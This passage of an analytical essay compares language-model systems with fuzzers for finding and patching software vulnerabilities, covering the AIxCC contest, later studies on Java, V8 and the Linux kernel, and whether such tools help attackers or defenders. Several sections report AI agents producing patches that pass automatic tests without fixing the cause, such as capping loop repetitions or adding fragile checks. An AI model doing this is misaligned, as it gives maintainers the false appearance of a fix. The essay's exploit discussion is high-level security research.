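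Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, was unimpressed by the bugs the organisers had added to it. On daniel.haxx.se, he describes three nearly identical null-pointer errors, in which the program tries to use memory address zero and crashes. Each was in the code for an invented protocol, one of which was called "totallyfineprotocl". Another bug copied a web server's X-Powered-By header into a 64-byte space without checking its length. Stenberg suspected that many current tools could find such flaws, and he did not know why the organisers had not reintroduced real bugs from curl's past.

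The organizers used synthetic bugs so that the bugs wouldn't be in the models' training data. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a model had found a bug or remembered it. This was a sensible choice for a contest about language models, even if it made the results less realistic.

Stenberg also underestimated the difficulty, at least for the systems of mid-2025. Judging by the types of error, two of his three null-pointer bugs are the only C bugs that neither the finalists nor the study's own fuzzing runs found. The faulty lines are trivial but hard to reach, and the contest's website had shown him only part of the code. Another curl task puzzled him because it listed no vulnerabilities. It was one of the eight tasks the organisers had included only for finding zero-days.

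Crude bugs can still favor one method over another. lkmidas noticed that a few bugs in the practice rounds appeared only if the input contained a string such as "crashycrashy". A model can read the string in the source, whereas a fuzzer has to guess it or copy it from a comparison in the program. Conversely, the organisers gave some projects, such as the proxy shadowsocks-libev, bugs that fuzzers find easily, because they wanted to test patching and the removal of duplicates there.

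The rules also helped both sides. The supplied harnesses and the crash requirement suited fuzzers, while delta-mode helped models by narrowing their search to a code change. The changes with injected bugs ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, short enough for a model to read at once. Those without injected bugs ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million, so a short change strongly suggested an injected bug.

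The rules probably favored fuzzers overall, since the harnesses and the crash requirement applied to all 63 bugs and delta-mode applied to only 30. But the contest also overstated how well models would do at searching a whole repository.

### Plain fuzzing on the same bugs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the 63 bugs fuzzing could find alone. They ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the contest's projects, without language models, and let them share inputs. They found 34 bugs, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Nearly every finalist's system included the same kind of fuzzing.

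That is more than the 28 vulnerabilities that Trail of Bits reports for Buttercup, which ran the same standard fuzzers and had models as well. The laboratory runs had an easier job, because they did not have to handle dozens of tasks without supervision. When finalists missed bugs that plain fuzzing could find, the study mostly blames practical problems:

- One bug in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that checked only once threw away valid PoVs.
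- A bug in the video decoder dav1d needed a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Buttercup used it successfully.
- Five bugs in shadowsocks-libev differed only by line number within one function, so some systems merged them and lost points.

Six of the seven finalists each solved between 7 and 16 bugs that plain fuzzing missed. Together they solved 22 such bugs, eight in C and 14 in Java, and 15 of the 22 were in delta-mode. The study attributes this mainly to language models. Its best evidence is FuzzingBrain, which had little besides basic fuzzing and models. The evidence from BugBuster is weaker because it also had directed fuzzers and a large collection of old test files.

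Input formats were one obstacle that models overcame. The third of Stenberg's null-pointer bugs needed an input in type-length-value form, in which each piece of data begins with its type and length. If a fuzzer changes a length at random, the harness misreads everything after it. The input must also make curl use the invented protocol. Curl calls that protocol's code through a function pointer, so the route is hard to trace with static analysis. A model can read the harness and the new code and write a script that calculates the lengths. At least one finalist triggered this bug, and plain fuzzing did not.

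Other bugs could be triggered only by input that met a logical condition. Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, should stop an archive from writing files outside the folder where it is unpacked. In one task, the injected code resolved any "../" in a file's path before it decoded URL-style escapes, rather than after. A file named "%2e%2e%2fnotes" therefore passes as harmless and is then decoded to "../notes", one folder up. As with a checksum, a half-correct guess may give a fuzzer no sign of progress. The trick is standard in web security, so a language model trained on that material could recognize it.

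The two curl bugs that nobody found required the input to pass through cryptographic steps, which involved XOR and bit-shift arithmetic, and AES encryption with Base64 encoding. The study found that models kept inventing wrong values, and it recommends having them check each step with a tool. Symbolic execution suits the XOR and shift arithmetic in principle, but Atlantis missed both bugs even with its concolic engines.

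In Java, the remaining failures were mostly in one PDFBox harness with six injected bugs that made the program either run forever or run out of memory. These symptoms look similar from bug to bug, so the systems struggled to tell the bugs apart. One easily triggered bug also kept stopping the program before it could reach others.

The SARIF warnings tested how well models could assess a reported bug without a crash as evidence. Eight of the 13 warnings were valid, so a system that called them all valid would have been right eight times. BugBuster, which relied mainly on a model's assessment, got ten right, and ARTIPHISHELL got nine. Thirteen warnings are too few to prove much, but these results give little reason to trust a model's assessment without other confirmation.

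### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The researchers had two simpler agents try to patch the 63 bugs: MultiRetrieval, a patching agent from Atlantis, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The researchers then reviewed by hand the patches that had passed every automatic check.

They found mistakes in 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). One patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, because converting a pixel's color there depends on its neighbors. For several endless loops, an agent limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

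The study puts the comparable error rate at 16% for Atlantis and 21% for Buttercup, and suggests that testing patches against several PoVs and having models review failed attempts helped. The comparison is rough, because these lower figures match the share of the teams' patches that DARPA's scoring counted as wrong. That scoring counted surplus patches as wrong even when they worked, and it could miss subtle changes in behaviour. The finalists also mostly patched bugs they had triggered, while the laboratory agents tried the whole set. Even so, an error rate of about one in five is too high to accept these patches without review.

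The finalists fixed 16 bugs that neither laboratory agent could fix, and the agents fixed nine that no finalist had. MultiRetrieval fixed one of those nine, a Wireshark bug, in the laboratory. In the contest, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each bug, and compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

### The missing ablation

These results do not show how much language models added to any one system. Measuring that would take an ablation, which means rerunning the same system with the models switched off, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any finalist's system. Their comparison with plain fuzzing does not isolate the models' effect either, because the finalists also differed in their starting inputs, sanitizers and extra fuzzers.

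The contest data cannot show how much the language models and the fuzzers each contributed. Each system ran only once in the scored round, although both fuzzing and language models depend partly on chance. The organisers designed the logs for monitoring and scoring, not for working out later why a system had succeeded or failed. An ablation of Atlantis would need at least one full run without its models and another without its fuzzers, each costing about $100,000 at the scale of the final.

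## Comparisons since the contest, and what they mean for attack and defence

### Gondar with and without its parts

Members of Team Atlanta have since run an ablation on Gondar, a bug finder for Java. An early version was a major part of Atlantis's Java finder. Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, compared a refined version with Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen were already public, 20 came from AIxCC, and the researchers planted the other 15.

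Gondar works backwards from sinks, the dangerous operations that Atlantis's Java finder targeted. A static analyser listed 8,262 sinks in the 22 projects. Ordinary analysis and a language model then discarded those that looked unreachable or harmless, leaving 383, including 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones. An exploration agent reads the code between the harness and a sink and writes an input meant to reach the sink. An exploitation agent tries to turn an input that has reached the sink into a PoV. In the Commons Compress example, the exploration agent would build a valid archive, and the exploitation agent would choose the file name that escapes the folder. Jazzer runs throughout and exchanges inputs with both agents.

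The table gives the number of vulnerabilities that each set-up triggered and the total cost, with fuzzing priced at cloud rates.

| Set-up | Triggered, of 54 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours per harness | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours per harness | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer, directed at the vulnerable sinks | 12 | $98 |
| Simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the vulnerable sinks | 16 | $117 |
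| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | $148 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

Jazzer triggered no additional bugs when given 33 times as much computing. The larger run did not reach 25 of the vulnerable sinks. It reached another 21 without triggering the bug, usually because the input needed a strict format or had to meet several conditions at once. On half of the targets, Jazzer reached 95% of its final code coverage within 15 minutes.

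Fleischer and colleagues point out that Gondar cost less than the large Jazzer run, but this comparison favours Gondar, because the small run triggered as many bugs as the large one for $98. The cost per extra bug is a better measure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gondar triggered 33 more bugs than the small run for an extra $2,954, or about $90 each. With GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download, it triggered 27 more for an extra $294, or about $11 each.

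The researchers used GPT-5 for the ablation. Removing the exploration agent cut the number of vulnerable sinks Gondar reached from 42 to 29, and removing the exploitation agent cut the number of bugs it triggered from 37 to 18. The full system also found seven bugs that neither Jazzer alone nor the agents' own inputs had found. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* gives an example from Apache ZooKeeper, where an agent built an almost correct archive and Jazzer's random changes corrected the rest. Seven may be an underestimate, because the exploitation agent's inputs came from a run in which Jazzer was already helping it, and agents working alone might have found fewer bugs.

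The most direct comparison between a model and a fuzzer comes from the simple agent, which triggered 16 bugs without a fuzzer's help. A version of Jazzer aimed at the same known locations triggered 12. Fleischer and colleagues attribute the much larger gap between the simple agent and Gondar to Gondar's design rather than to the model's ability. Spending also differed, since the simple agent spent $19 on model time and Gondar spent $2,954 on the same model. But Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B spent only about $50 and still triggered 29 bugs, so the design probably explains most of the gap.

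All 54 vulnerabilities are of the type Gondar was designed to find, and some of the public ones may have been in the models' training data. They are also all in Java. In the contest, plain fuzzing did badly on Java bugs but well on C bugs, so a fivefold advantage is unlikely in C.

### Big Sleep against Fuzzilli

Google compared a language model with a much stronger fuzzer. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports how two of the company's tools performed on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built specifically to test JavaScript engines, which it does by generating JavaScript programs. Big Sleep is a language-model agent that reviews code and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both look for bugs in newly added code and report them through the same system. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts on a change within hours, while Big Sleep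 runs once a day.

Groß, who works for Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, counted the reports from April to September 2026. The lead changed hands each time he filtered them:

| Reports | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 316 | 441 |
| Bugs classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that developers acted on | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's early reports included many faults in V8's configuration, which were real but had little effect on security. Removing them put Fuzzilli well ahead. But many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates that the reporting system had failed to recognize. In one case, the system filed and closed a bug on the same day because the test case no longer worked, most likely after a developer fixed the same bug under another number. Groß therefore kept only vulnerabilities that at least one fix referred to, and dropped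 duplicates and intended behaviour. This removed about four-fifths of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and about half of Big Sleep's.

Groß calls the result, 45 to 37, roughly a tie. Whether one tool could replace the other depends more on how much their findings overlap. The overlap in the bug tracker was 25%, but comparing tracker entries tends to underestimate it, presumably because developers may fix a bug that one tool has reported before the other gets to it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated the overlap at about 60%. That could be too high if the model's training data included some of the older bugs. Even a 60% overlap leaves roughly two in five vulnerabilities that only one of the methods could find, and Groß recommends that software makers use both.

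He did not compare the cost per bug. Google's engineers have done some work to make the fuzzing infrastructure efficient, but not Big Sleep, and they have not tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible. A cost ratio calculated now would mostly reflect these engineering choices.

Gondar beat Jazzer by 41 to 8, while Fuzzilli nearly matched Big Sleep. The two comparisons involved different kinds of bug, but also different kinds of fuzzer. Jazzer is a general tool for Java, whereas Fuzzilli is built specifically for JavaScript engines such as V8. Few projects have such a specialised fuzzer, so a typical project may well gain more from a model than V8 did.

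### Do stronger models need less machinery?

Gondar and Big Sleep both depend on engineering around the model, but some results from 2026 suggest that stronger models need less of it. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

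The largest single result concerns the Linux kernel. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described one run that validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use. Each of the 948 let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. They came from a larger set of 1,724 bugs that the system had reproduced, according to Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability. Team Atlanta had spent nearly twice as much per PoV in the final, and a PoV there only had to crash the program. (Its figure included cloud computing, though, and OpenAI's covers only the model.)

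This run still needed supporting software, but that was mostly more agents. According to Leong, scout agents chose which code to examine and analyst agents looked for suspicious logic. Others reproduced the bugs on isolated virtual machines, tested whether they were exploitable and drafted patches. Theori had divided the work in RoboDuck in much the same way.

The total of 948 does not show how many of these bugs a kernel fuzzer would have found for $1.2 million. Not all of them were unknown, either. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, notes that people were publicly discussing a third of them. More generally, the bugs left in heavily fuzzed software are largely the ones that fuzzers miss. A long list of new finds in such software is good evidence that models add something, but it cannot show that the earlier fuzzing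 was unnecessary.

Anthropic did test fuzzing, but on logic bugs, which fuzzing is poorly suited to finding. A logic bug breaks a rule that the software should follow, often an unwritten one. If the image reader returned the caption of the previous picture, nothing would crash and no sanitizer would report an error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a model to find such bugs and concluded that the simplest worked best. The test used 21 known bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unpatched source code. A bug counted as found if one of the model's inputs made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently.

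Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results:

| Method | Given only the source code | Also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution run by a model | 0 | 13 spotted by reading, 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

A fuzzer given only the source code has no crash to signal that it has found a bug. This can't fully explain why fuzzing found so few bugs, because it found just one even when the model had the rule to check. The inputs that break these rules may also be hard to reach by random changes. In the symbolic-execution trial, most of the findings came from the model's reading of the code, and the engine confirmed few of them.

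The study also supports Theori's argument that a model-based system improves "for free" as the underlying models improve. With code review alone and no hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. These results don't cover memory errors in C, where fuzzers are strongest. AIxCC would have given no points for most logic bugs, because they don't cause a crash.

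Random testing can still find logic bugs if a model supplies the rules. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, writes properties that should always hold, and has a tool generate inputs to break them. It found that a NumPy function that should return only positive numbers sometimes returned negative ones, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. The agent's task was easier than the one in Anthropic's fuzzing trial, because it could report any bug in more than 100 packages rather than having to find particular ones. Of 50 reports the researchers checked, 56% were valid, as were 86% of the reports that a model had scored highest.

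Reading code also has weaknesses. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a safety check in image-processing code that appears to compare two formats but skips the comparison for one special value. An agent that follows the ordinary path through the check concludes that the code is secure. One example is weak evidence, and a stronger model might well spot the exception. But a tool that runs the code does not have to judge whether the check works.

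### Does this help defenders or attackers?

Attackers and defenders can both use any tool that finds vulnerabilities. AIxCC limited the danger by asking only for crashes, which usually take much more work to turn into control of a program, and by rewarding patches more than discoveries. But all seven systems are public, so anyone can use them.

Defenders have some advantages. They can test code before they release it, as Google does with V8, and fix bugs before attackers can exploit them in users' software. They also have the harnesses and know what the software should do. The released systems have begun to find real bugs outside the contest. The Open Source Security Foundation hosts OSS-CRS, a project for running these systems on open-source software, and Team Atlanta reports that Gondar has found a zero-day in a widely used Java database through that project. One more zero-day is a modest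 result so far, but projects can repeat such scans cheaply. Gondar's entire benchmark run with GLM-5 cost less than $400.

Companies with stronger models now also offer help. Anthropic scans open-source projects for free if they sign up, and says that maintainers who used to receive mostly worthless AI-written reports now receive good ones. OpenAI reports that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws it found.

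The case that attackers gain more starts with exploits becoming much easier to write. In OpenAI's run, 55% of the bugs that the system reproduced became working exploits. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model found against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Some let an attacker take control remotely with little or no action by the victim. Asking for a crashing input was fairly safe in 2025, when turning it into an attack still took an expert, but it is much less safe if a model can do that step too.

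Both companies held back the models behind these results, at least at first, but other developers may not. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits and that its developer released it without meaningful safeguards. An attacker could connect such a model to any of the seven AIxCC systems, but the systems probably add little to the danger. If a strong model can find serious flaws with almost no prompting, an attacker who has one does not need a system from 2025, and withholding the systems would mainly have hurt maintainers with small budgets.

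Attackers also gain whenever bugs are found faster than they are fixed. A ProPublica investigation, which Techdirt republished in August 2026, found that Claude Mythos Preview was uncovering bugs at Microsoft faster than engineers could patch them. In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Anthropic has collected more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, but people have checked only about 6,000 of them.

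Nobody knows how many of the rest are real. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly complains that, without the rate of false alarms in Mythos's unfiltered output, outsiders cannot tell how much skilled work it still requires. False alarms make more work for defenders than for attackers, because a maintainer has to go through the whole list, whereas an attacker can stop at the first exploit that works.

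Cheap patches would close the gap if they were reliable. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether they are at the security company 1Password, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities from the spring of 2026, in software that included Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The models had one attempt in some runs, could revise a patch after a validator checked it in others, and worked freely in the rest. The researchers also varied how complete and accurate the instructions were.

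A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the bug and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. Many patches closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them.

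That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The researchers deliberately chose bugs whose official fixes were complicated, and simpler bugs should be easier to fix. They also gave the models poor information in some runs and relied largely on the same two models to grade the patches. But the failures closely resemble those in the laboratory patches for the AIxCC bugs, and the problem persisted a year later despite stronger models.

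For now, the price of generating a patch does not include the cost of having someone check it. Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 kernel flaws, but OpenAI says only that it generated patches. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that human researchers reviewed the findings before sending them, with the proposed fixes, to the kernel's maintainers, who still have to decide which to accept.
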